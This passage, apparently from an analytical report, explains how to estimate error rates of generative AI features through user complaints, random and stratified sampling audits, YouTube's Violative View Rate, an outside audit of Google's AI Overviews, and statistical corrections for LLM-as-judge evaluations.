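An AI summary might also change what a witness remembers, but the evidence is thin. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article, then had each person read an honest or misleading summary of it, discuss it with an honest or misleading chatbot, or do neither. People who read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than those in the control and honest conditions, but the difference could have been due to chance, according to PsyPost's *Conversational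 AI can increase false memory formation*. The misleading chatbot had the strongest effect.

The experiment therefore neither shows nor rules out that a summary alone can distort memory. If the groups were of equal size, each had only 36 people, and a study that small can easily miss a moderate effect. The participants had read an article rather than witnessed an event, so the result may not carry over to witnesses. Any effect may depend on how much the summary leaves out, how sure people were of the detail beforehand, and how soon someone asks them about it.

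If the effect is real, some witnesses won't complain about a false summary because it has replaced their memory of the detail. Others will complain about one error while repeating another that they absorbed from the same summary. A company that treats a witness's report as the correct version could then introduce a new error while trying to correct the summary.

Checking the original helps users notice errors in a summary, but having a summary makes them less likely to check. *First Impressions* cites research showing that users who see an AI summary of search results are less likely to click on the links that follow. The users with the best chance of noticing an error are therefore those who read the source even though the summary is mainly meant to save them from doing so.

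### Why some complaints work within days

Public complaints can work quickly when the feature is conspicuous. Two large companies withdrew AI image features in July 2026, one after three days and the other after less than a day.

The first was part of Muse Image, an image generator that Meta released on Tuesday, July 7. Users could mention any public Instagram account in a request, and the tool would use that account's photos to make a new picture (Miller, 2026, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*). Meta had included all public accounts automatically. People quickly began posting instructions for opting out, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings (Veiga, 2026, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*). Meta withdrew the feature on Friday, after three days (PYMNTS, 2026, *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash*),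 and said that it had "missed the mark".

Google's feature, which let users generate AI pictures on top of the satellite images in Google Earth, was even shorter-lived. Google announced it on Thursday, July 30, as a way to "bring history to life" or give a favorite place "a makeover", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google Earth removes artificial intelligence image generation feature*. Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, used it to add a nonexistent nuclear reactor to a satellite image, as Combs (2026) reports in *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature*. Researchers who use satellite images to verify events were furious that the feature could spread disinformation. Google withdrew it on Friday, less than a day after releasing it, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools*.

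In both cases, people objected to the feature's purpose. An actor could object to Meta's tool from a description alone, without finding a bad picture. Van Ess could produce his evidence on demand and show it to everyone, but a user can't make a phone produce a false summary of a sister's message whenever a journalist asks to see one.

The chance that a company hears about an error also depends heavily on how many people see it. Under the assumptions used earlier, each reader of an error has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a useful report. If only one person sees the error, that is also the chance that the company hears about it. If 10,000 people see it and act independently, the chance rises to 63%, and with 50,000 readers it is over 99%. Complaints are therefore much more likely to reveal an error in widely read public text than one in private text, even when users are equally likely to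 report either.

Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, treats the two withdrawals as a sign that companies now face a backlash for putting generative AI into everything. That seems right for features that people can see and argue about. Notification summaries and hidden search titles are unlikely to face the same pressure, because most users don't know there is anything to be angry about. Apple's false news alerts were fairly visible for this kind of feature, and Apple still took about eleven weeks from the feature's release to suspend news summaries.

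How easily a company can give up the feature matters as well. Meta and Google withdrew features that almost nobody depended on, and Microsoft's polls were just as easy to give up. But Google valued its Discover headlines and kept them despite public criticism.

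## Estimating the error rate from a random sample

In a sampling audit, a company draws a feature's artifacts at random, has people check them, and uses the results to estimate how common faults are among all the artifacts. Unlike user complaints, the audit doesn't favor conspicuous errors, because an artifact's chance of selection doesn't depend on whether anyone found it odd.

Sampling works well for common errors and badly for very rare ones, and a little arithmetic shows why.

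### The chance of finding an error

Suppose a share p of all artifacts is faulty. If a reviewer checks one at random, the chance that it is fine is 1 − p. If the reviewer checks n artifacts, each drawn independently, the chance that all of them are fine is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one fault is whatever remains:

chance of at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

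For the example feature, p is 1 in 1,000 for any error and 1 in 1,000,000 for a grave one.

| Artifacts checked | Time at 30 seconds each | Chance of finding any error | Chance of finding a grave error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 minutes | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 63% | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 33 hours | 98% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 833 hours | Almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 3,000,000 | 25,000 hours | Almost 100% | 95% |

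Four or five reviewers could check 4,000 artifacts a day, and on nearly every day they would find at least one error. But they would find a grave error only about once every 250 days, and by then the feature would have made 2,500 grave errors.

The formula doesn't include the total number of artifacts, so a sample of 4,000, which is 0.04% of a day's output, would reveal just as much about a feature that produced 10 billion a day. But the sample needs to be random. Artifacts from one afternoon or one country tend to share faults, so 4,000 of them can contain much less information than 4,000 from everywhere. The company also can't sample artifacts it hasn't kept. For summaries generated on users' phones, it would first have to find users willing to share theirs, and those users may not be typical.

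### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the reviewers check 4,000 artifacts and find nothing wrong. The error rate probably isn't zero, so how high could it be? The usual approach is to look for the rate at which a clean sample would be a 1-in-20 event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of samples of that size would contain no errors.

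If reviewers check a random sample of 4,000 outputs and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 0.075%. For a feature that produces 10 million outputs a day, an error rate at that bound would mean 7,500 faulty outputs a day.

Showing that grave errors occur in no more than one in a million outputs takes about 3 million checks that find none, or some 3,100 eight-hour shifts. The feature's true error rate would have to be well below one in a million to have a good chance of passing, because at exactly one in a million, 3 million checks would find no grave errors only 5% of the time. If the reviewers found one, they would need about 4.7 million checks in total to support the same bound.

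The rule helps in judging published tests. Pinterest had experts rate the phrases for 140 images, and even if they had found no faults, up to about 2% of images could still have had them. If all 165,000 listening reports in Spotify's sample had been fine, the upper bound would have been 0.0018%, or about 25,000 of the 1.4 billion reports.

These estimates assume that reviewers recognize every fault. If they miss one in five, the upper limit implied by 4,000 clean checks rises from 7,500 faulty artifacts a day to about 9,400. False alarms also distort the result, especially when faults are rare. Reviewers who wrongly reject one good artifact in 1,000 would double the measured error rate of the example feature. Rechecking the rejected artifacts fixes this with little work, since there are only a handful of them. Correcting for missed faults takes more work, because somebody has to recheck artifacts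 that passed.

### How precise the estimate is

Most samples will contain errors. Reviewers would find an average of four in 4,000 artifacts from the example feature. Finding four suggests an error rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.26%, or from 2,700 to 25,600 errors a day. A team that found four errors one day and eight the next would have no reason to think anything had changed.

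The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many checks. Estimating an error rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 384,000 checks. Over three months, that is roughly 4,200 a day, which five people could manage. Reading every output would take around 10,400 people.

### Sampling more where errors are likely

A company usually has some idea of where the errors are, so it can sort the artifacts into groups by expected risk, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. This method, stratified sampling, gives a more precise estimate from the same number of checks.

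Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, uses an opinion poll to show how fixing the number of people sampled from each group makes an estimate more precise. Suppose 90% of people belong to a group in which 5% support some policy, and the other 10% belong to a group in which 50% do. Overall support is 9.5%. A simple random sample of 200 people estimates this with a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points, partly because the number sampled from the evenly divided group varies by chance. Fixing that number at 20, or 10% of the sample, cuts the margin to 3.6 points. Raising it to 40, and sampling 20 fewer people from the group where nearly everyone agrees, cuts it to 3.4 points.

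The sample now contains twice as many people from the small group as it should, so the pollster can't just count supporters and divide by 200. The estimate has to weight each stratum by its real size:

estimated rate = sum over all strata of (stratum's share of the whole × fault rate found in its sample)

The best split of a fixed number of checks gives each stratum a sample proportional to W × √(r(1 − r)), where W is its share of all outputs and r is its expected fault rate. Large strata get more checks, and so do strata whose rate is closer to 50%, where each result is harder to predict. As Barnett points out, a stratum with no faults would need only one check, although nobody could know in advance that it had none.

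### YouTube's Violative View Rate

The best-documented example of this method comes from content moderation. YouTube's Violative View Rate is the percentage of video views that go to videos breaking the site's rules. Estimating it poses the same statistical problem as checking the outputs of a generative feature, because the volume is enormous, faults are rare, and reviewers can look at only a small fraction. According to YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, the company has tracked the rate since 2017 and uses it as the main measure of its work on harmful content.

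A classifier gives each video a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for videos more likely to break the rules. YouTube sorts views into four strata by score, plus a fifth for videos without a score, such as those uploaded shortly before the sampling. Every day it draws random views from each stratum, so videos with more views are more likely to be sampled. Trained reviewers judge each sampled video, and YouTube combines the five results using the weighted formula. It also resets the five sample sizes daily, based on the violation rates of the preceding 90 days. If violations became more common among low-scoring videos, reviewers would check more of them.

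Barnett, a statistician at MIT, illustrates this with an invented population of views and a daily sample of 4,000, about the size YouTube used. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Views sampled | Violations expected in the sample | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 | 0.04 points |
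| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 | 0.05 points |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 | 0.05 points |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 | 0.05 points |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 | 0.01 points |
| All views | 100% | 0.2% | 4,000 | 24.4 | 0.2 points |

Reviewers would find about 24 violations a day, compared with eight in a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing 24 by 4,000 would give 0.6%, three times the true rate, so the weights are needed to correct the estimate.

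The standard deviation of the daily estimate, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views to match that. One day's estimate still has a margin of about 0.11 points around a rate of 0.2%, which is too wide to be much use. Averaging over the 91 days of a quarter narrows the margin to about 0.01 points. YouTube's published figure for the first quarter of 2021 had the same margin, at 0.18% plus or minus 0.01 points.

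Barnett also tried splitting the four scored strata into eight, but this reduced the standard deviation only to 0.052 points. Moving the boundaries brought no improvement. He endorsed the method "wholeheartedly".

Google commissioned and paid for his assessment. That doesn't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can repeat, but he had no access to YouTube's underlying data and didn't evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. (His conclusion also gives the rate as about 0.01%, which contradicts his own table. That figure is the margin of error.)

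The estimate is weakest where it depends on reviewers' decisions. YouTube lets reviewers consult colleagues and language experts, and waits 14 days after a quarter ends so that they can correct mistakes. But Google acknowledges in its *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* that the published intervals leave out reviewer error. If reviewers wrongly rejected one in every 2,000 acceptable videos, the measured rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points, five times the stated margin.

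Google's *Transparency Report* puts the rate at 0.08% to 0.09% for the last quarter of 2024, or eight or nine views in every 10,000, down from 0.63% to 0.72% at the end of 2017. This drop of nearly 90% is too large to be explained by sampling error, but it doesn't reflect progress alone, because the method and the rules both changed. Until 2019, for example, the figure covered only the last 28 days of each quarter. And the rate rose slightly when YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Some previously acceptable videos now counted as violations.

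How an error is defined can affect the estimated rate far more than the sampling does. Woods (2026), in *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money*, describes a study by the Global Disinformation Index, where he is policy research director. Five language models labeled 19,297 videos, and analysts reviewed 200 by hand. The group used a broader definition of hate speech than YouTube does, so YouTube permits much of what the study flagged, and the same video could count as an error in the group's audit but not in YouTube's. Woods answers that this gap "is the point", because YouTube's narrow definition decides which videos earn money. The study can't estimate a rate for all of YouTube because it covered 100 channels that the group classified as publishing hate speech.

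Companies with generative features also have to choose what counts as an error. The line that passed review at Taobao, "Roam mountains rivers backpack journey companion", is an error if clumsy wording counts, but not if only false claims do. A company could therefore lower its published error rate considerably by rewriting its instructions to reviewers, without changing the feature.

### Counting artifacts, views or harm

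YouTube counts views because it considers them a better guide to harm than the number of bad videos or the speed of removal. A violating video that stays up for more than a day but gets 100 views probably does less damage than one that thousands of people watch in the few hours before its removal.

For many generative features, counting outputs and counting views would give nearly the same error rate. Each Spotify report, for example, had one intended reader. The choice matters a lot for Google Discover's headlines and Taobao's stored recommendation lines, because many people can see the same one. If a company sampled Taobao's lines from storage, a line that nobody saw would count as much as one shown to a million shoppers. Sampling from the log of what appeared on screens would avoid this.

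A rate based on views also depends on what counts as a view. YouTube planned to change its public view counts from August 24, 2026, and many creators could expect higher numbers (Combs, 2026, *YouTube to change how it counts video views*). When YouTube changed the counts for its short videos in 2025, Google kept the old method for its transparency reporting. This was sensible because if a looser definition mostly added views of harmless videos, the violation rate would fall even though people were seeing just as many bad ones.

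Averages can also hide who gets the errors. *Measuring Risk II* (2026), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a technology policy center, reports that Snap samples public stories on Snapchat to estimate how many break its rules. The company redacted the rates for self-harm and dangerous activities. KGI criticizes another of Snap's measures, the average time that minors spend on each feature, because an average reveals little about the people at greatest risk. The same is true of error rates. A feature with an overall error rate of 0.1% could have a rate of 0.05% for 95% of its users and just over 1% for the rest, perhaps because they write in a language the model handles badly. Making those users a separate stratum would reveal the gap.

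Counting errors by harm comes closest to what a company presumably cares about, but it is the hardest to do because someone has to decide, without an agreed scale, how much worse a false medical summary is than a clumsy title. If a grave error does 10,000 times the harm of an ordinary one, the example feature's 10 grave errors a day would cause 91% of all the harm.

A daily sample of 4,000 outputs would almost never include one of the day's 10 grave errors, so on a typical day the estimate would leave out 91% of the harm. About once in 250 days, the sample would include one, and that day's estimate would be 2,500 grave errors instead of 10. The estimates would average out to the right answer over a very long time, but each day's estimate would be far too low or far too high.

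### An outside audit of Google's AI Overviews

Outsiders can't sample a company's logs, so they have to generate their own outputs. The best-known recent attempt looked at AI Overviews, the generated answers Google displays above its search results. These are more conspicuous than the features covered so far, but Google can't have a person check each one either.

The New York Times asked the AI startup Oumi to test Google's AI overviews, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article. The test used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with known answers. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

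Oumi, which sells a platform for building AI models, says its software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and converted the picture to text. If no overview appeared, the software waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. Oumi then used one judge model to compare the overview with the known answer and another to compare it with the pages it cited.

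With a sample this size, chance would move the result by only about one point either way, so the improvement from 85% to 91% on these questions is real unless the judging or the selection of usable overviews changed between the two rounds.

The judges are harder to assess. Oumi checked a small sample by hand and reports that its own model raised no false alarms on 25 accurate overviews. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 12%. That bound may be lower if Oumi counted individual claims rather than whole overviews, as its reported miss rate of about 3% of faults suggests.

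Here too the result depends on the definition of a fault. The fault rate for the February overviews was 9% if only incorrect answers counted, and 61% if answers not fully supported by the pages they cited counted too. An overview was also considered correct if it answered the question, even if other details were wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions one that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date of death.

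Google called the study seriously flawed. Its spokesman, Ned Adriance, said that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google." Oumi replied that Google prefers a corrected version of the test, which contains about a quarter of the original questions, and that Gemini models score within about three points on the two versions. That largely answers the complaint about wrong answers, although three points is not trivial next to an error rate of nine percent. It doesn't answer the complaint about what people search for, because the corrected version takes its questions from the same unrepresentative set.

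### How many errors an hour

The Times article estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour by multiplying the error rate by Google's traffic. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million.

This calculation only works if every search produces an overview, which isn't the case. Oumi's own software had to allow for searches without one. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of all searches show an overview and got 225 billion wrong answers a year. That is about 616 million a day, or 26 million an hour. (Search Engine Land managed to be further apart within one article, with "millions" of wrong answers a day in the introduction and tens of millions an hour in the text.)

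The error rate on ordinary searches is just as uncertain as the share that show an overview. The table gives the number of wrong answers per hour for different combinations of the two. Only the 9% error rate comes from a measurement, which used SimpleQA.

| Share of searches with an overview | 9% wrong | 3% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 17 million | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 26 million | 8.6 million | 2.9 million |
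| 20% | 10 million | 3.4 million | 1.1 million |

The highest figure is 45 times the lowest. Even the lowest is above a million an hour, so the general concern still holds, but the headline number could be far too high.

### Why benchmark questions are not a sample of traffic

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions chosen to be useful for comparing models, and questions that every model gets right don't help with that. For SimpleQA, OpenAI kept questions that at least one AI model had got wrong in a screening round, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. This pushes the error rate up. OpenAI also designed the test for models without internet access, whereas an overview can use search results.

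Real searches have a different mix from benchmark questions. Many people want a shop's opening hours, a recipe or a website whose address they can't remember, and popular searches recur millions of times. In a benchmark, each question counts once, so a question about the year Bob Marley's house became a museum weighs as much as a popular search.

The true error rate is probably below 9% for simple facts, but it may not be for all searches, because a benchmark can leave out difficult searches as well as easy ones. The Times article opens with a man who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and got an overview denying that there were credible reports of his death. A fixed list of questions with settled answers contains no breaking news and few requests for advice, where a mistake could do more harm than a wrong opening year for a museum.

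Oumi's procedure further changed the mix of overviews in the sample, because it analyzed only those whose citations all linked to specific passages that its software could find. This excluded overviews with broken or vaguer citations, and those overviews may well have been less accurate.

The audit still shows that the overviews answered a substantial share of thousands of difficult questions incorrectly, and that this share fell after a change of model. Estimating the error rate for actual traffic requires a random sample of the overviews that Google has displayed, which only Google can draw. Google has published a test in which Gemini 3 on its own was wrong 28% of the time, and says that overviews do better because they use search results. The Times article quotes no figure from Google for the overviews themselves.

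### When the average is enough

A sampling audit measures average quality, so it is enough only when the average is what matters. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes "if we care very little about any small number of decisions." Only the system's average behavior matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

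Christiano wanted to separate two research problems, choosing a good objective for a system and making sure that it never fails disastrously, so that he could work on the objective first. He wasn't describing products, but his reasoning fits minor product features rather well. Developers of a low-stakes system don't have to anticipate every tricky input. When inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but people collect the new cases and retrain it, which improves its behavior. Little harm is done in the meantime because no single decision matters much.

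Christiano also states the idea mathematically. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is that the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, should grow no faster than ρk√T. If T rises a hundredfold, this limit rises only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. The limit is only meaningful if ρk, the most damage the system can do before anyone corrects it, is small compared with everything at stake. A proof exists for simpler kinds of models. Christiano argues that something similar should hold for neural networks but doesn't prove it.

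Generated titles for rows of laptops fit this description. A bad title wastes a few seconds of a shopper's time, so a company would probably be doing enough if it sampled a few thousand titles each quarter and corrected the errors it found.

Suppose the company behind the example feature needs two weeks to find and correct a fault. In that time the feature produces 140 million artifacts, of which about 140,000 are wrong. If each ordinary error wastes five seconds, users lose less than 200 hours in total, spread over a great many people. But about 140 of the errors are grave. Since ρ is the harm done by the worst single decision, one summary that attributes a positive medical test to the wrong person is enough to make it large. By Christiano's definition, a feature that makes rare but grave errors isn't low-stakes, however good its average output is.

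Retraining also can't repair every harm. Even if Microsoft had retrained its poll generator overnight, Lilie James's family might still have seen the poll. Retraining needs the right objective too, because daily retraining to win clicks, as at Taobao, wouldn't necessarily make a feature more truthful. Christiano's argument assumes a good objective, which many of these features lack. In a later review of his post, one reader argues that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, but even if that is true, companies still have to use them.

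Christiano warns that a situation can become dangerous through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand. The stereotyped summaries that AI Forensics found are a mild version of this. Sampling can reveal such patterns, but only if reviewers record the right details and not just whether each summary is accurate.

A company can also reduce the harm from errors by narrowing the feature. Apple did this in January 2025 when it suspended summaries for news apps, and a messaging app could show the original text whenever a message mentions a diagnosis or a death. A random sample would then come closer to being enough for the remaining outputs. But these exclusions cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Finding the others takes a search aimed at rare failures, because a random sample of 4,000 will almost always miss them.

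## Using a model to review another model's output

Four or five people need a day to read a random sample of 4,000 artifacts. A judge model, which grades another model's output, could check all 10 million artifacts that the example feature produces in a day. But judges make mistakes too, and when only 1 artifact in 1,000 is wrong, a judge's false alarms can easily outnumber the errors it finds.

### What the judge sees and what it decides

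Software takes an artifact from a log, or intercepts it just before it appears on screen, and puts it into a prompt. The prompt also contains a rubric describing the fault to look for, and it often includes the source text. The reviewing model, or judge, returns a verdict, usually pass or fail, and may add a short reason. A fail verdict is called a flag.

Companies differ in how they handle flagged outputs. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, runs 21 model judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as false facts, excessive praise or text that breaks off. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that the flags go to analysts and don't remove anything. The team may then fix the software, rewrite a prompt or decide not to release a change.

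The material in the prompt can matter more than the choice of judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran the same judges with and without the source text. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant answered that its sources didn't give enough information, although one source gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, since declining to guess looks careful. When the prompt included the sources, it flagged the answer.

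On one large dataset, three judge models scored 57% to 59% for balanced accuracy without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed, so guessing scores 50%. The cheapest judge with the source did far better than the most expensive one without it.

Extra material can also make a judge less precise. When Kumar and colleagues put a correct reference summary beside a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision that the article had added. Presumably the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A small part of the source was usually enough, since the most relevant 11% preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors. Most of the numerical predictions from the researchers' theory failed, so their measurements are more useful than the theory.

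A model reviewing a notification summary needs the original alerts. To review Microsoft's poll, it would have needed a rule about when to run polls at all. A model comparing Spotify's reports with the listening data would probably have missed the timezone bug, because the reports matched data for the wrong day.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Two numbers describe a judge's performance. Sensitivity is the share of faulty artifacts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound artifacts it flags. Suppose the example feature's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

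| Artifacts in one day | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Sound | 199,800 | 9,790,200 | 9,990,000 |
| All | 208,800 | 9,791,200 | 10,000,000 |

Only 4.3% of the judge's flags mark real errors. The judge classifies 98% of all artifacts correctly, which is less than the 99.9% it would get by never flagging anything.

The flags narrow the search, because about 1 flagged artifact in 23 is wrong, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall. But reading them all at 30 seconds each would take 218 people a full shift every day. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct.

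Pinterest has this problem when it estimates how many views go to posts that break its rules. It therefore words its prompts to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

The assumed 90% and 2% may be generous. A judge that missed 20% of errors and wrongly flagged 20% of sound artifacts would have a balanced accuracy of 80%, about the best that Kumar and colleagues measured on that dataset. It would raise about 2 million false alarms a day on the example feature.

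MagicSchool's judges produced 140,000 fail verdicts over six months. The team had a second model re-examine them, and in 94% of cases it did not confirm the fault. On a test set of 2,482 invented cases, only 24 of the 4,002 flags were real.

The team rewrote the rubrics to fail only clear and serious faults, chose a model for each judge separately, and ran many of the judges up to five times, flagging an output only if it failed every time. Flags on the test set fell to 88, of which 43 were real. That is a large improvement, even considering that the team tuned the judges on this same test set and checked the two batches of flags in different ways. The new judges also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate set, but the team had deliberately made those failures obvious.

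### Estimating the true error rate from the flags

A company can still estimate its error rate from a judge that raises many false alarms, provided it knows how often the judge is wrong. Let θ be the true error rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The flag rate q is the sum of real detections and false alarms:

q = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

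true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The example feature's flag rate is 2.088%, so the estimate is (0.02088 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.001, which equals the true rate of 0.1%.

Unfortunately, the company has to measure the judge's error rates, and a tiny mistake in the false-positive rate ruins the result.

| Measured false-positive rate | Estimated error rate |
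|---|---|
| 1.9% | 0.21% |
| 2.0% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 2.1% | −0.01% |

Measuring the false positive rate as 1.9% instead of 2% doubles the estimate, and measuring it as 2.1% makes the estimate negative, which is impossible. Errors in measuring sensitivity matter much less. If the company measured sensitivity as 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only to 0.11%.

People would have to check about 75,000 correct outputs to measure a false-positive rate of 2% to within 0.1 percentage points. Even then, the uncertainty would be as large as the outputs' own error rate. The judge's behavior can also change without warning. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's fact-checking judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses hadn't become less accurate.

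The same difficulty affects a company that only wants to show that its error rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that converts the limit into a flag rate, using judge error rates estimated from a small set of human labels. For the example feature, a limit of 0.1% becomes a flag rate of 2.088%. An error rate of 0.2% would produce a flag rate of 2.176%, so the test depends on detecting a difference of 0.088 percentage points.

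The correction can't help if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for AI agents that handle transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the faults, and it flagged nothing in one set of conversations. A flag rate of zero could mean that there are no errors or that the judge can't recognize them, and only human checks can show which.

Pinterest normally reports its figure uncorrected and corrects it once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The example feature's judge has a false-positive rate equal to 96% of its flag rate.

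### Newer ways to combine human and judge labels

Recent papers add margins of error to the correction or replace it with something more precise.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval for the corrected rate. It accounts for chance variation in both the sample that the judge labels and the smaller one that people label to measure the judge's error rates. In simulations with 1,000 judge labels and 200 human ones, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

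Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's flag rate without separate estimates of its sensitivity and false-positive rate. People check a random sample that the judge has also labeled, and the company calculates how far the judge's flag rate in the sample exceeds the rate of errors people found. It then subtracts that excess from the judge's overall flag rate. Suppose people check 4,000 artifacts and find four errors, while the judge flags 84 of the same artifacts. The judge has flagged 80 too many, or 2% of the sample. Subtracting this from the overall flag rate of 2.088% gives an estimated error rate of 0.088%.

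A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human verdicts poorly. If the judge's verdicts have no predictive value, PPI++ uses only the human sample.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction with any imperfect judge, and that optimal tuning gives the best precision possible. They tested the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, using a tenth of the votes as human labels. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which made them nearly useless, while the tuned intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

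The older correction, Rogan–Gladen, has one advantage. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased if the error rate in live traffic differs from the rate in the human-labeled set, as long as the judge's own error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case. A company with an old set of labels might therefore prefer Rogan–Gladen, but one that already checks a random sample every day has little reason to.

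*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the true error rate when the judge's own error rates are known only within bounds. The method calculates these bounds from the human labels, then finds the combination of true error rate, judge sensitivity and judge false-positive rate that best explains all the labels while keeping the judge's error rates within the bounds. This makes the estimate more stable when human labels are scarce. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when the researchers also grouped items by the judge's confidence.

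The risk is that the bounds are wrong. In the simplified case that Shen and colleagues analyze, which uses fixed values for the judge's error rates, wrong values cause a bias that more data doesn't remove. When failures are rare, most of the bias comes from a mistake in the false-positive rate, as in the simple correction.

### When a judge reduces the human work

All these methods need people to label some artifacts, so a company could skip the judge and use the same people for an ordinary random audit. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tests when the judge is worth having. Eight models answered exam questions and judged one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of answering model and judge. The questions included 8,000 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. Both tests have answer keys, so the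 researchers could calculate exactly how often each judge was wrong.

On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model needed fewer human labels than a direct audit of the same precision, and on MMMU-Pro none did. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, needed about 31% fewer labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but that pair needed four times as many labels as a direct audit. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge could be right most of the time without being good at spotting the wrong ones.

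The test favored the judges by assuming unlimited free verdicts and an ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers for people to label, and by leaving out the cost of finding the incorrect ones. When Choi and colleagues added the price of the judge, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 for the best pair to $21.55 for the worst.

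The test put the judges at a disadvantage by using a Rogan–Gladen estimate, the least precise of the main corrections, so its results don't show that judges would be useless with better statistics.

Unlike exam questions, live captions and summaries have no answer key, and people may disagree about whether a summary is misleading. But comparing a summary with a short message may be easier for a judge than checking a difficult exam answer. How well judges perform also depends on the task. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges beat human-only review at predicting people's preferences between chatbots, but one did on a second benchmark.

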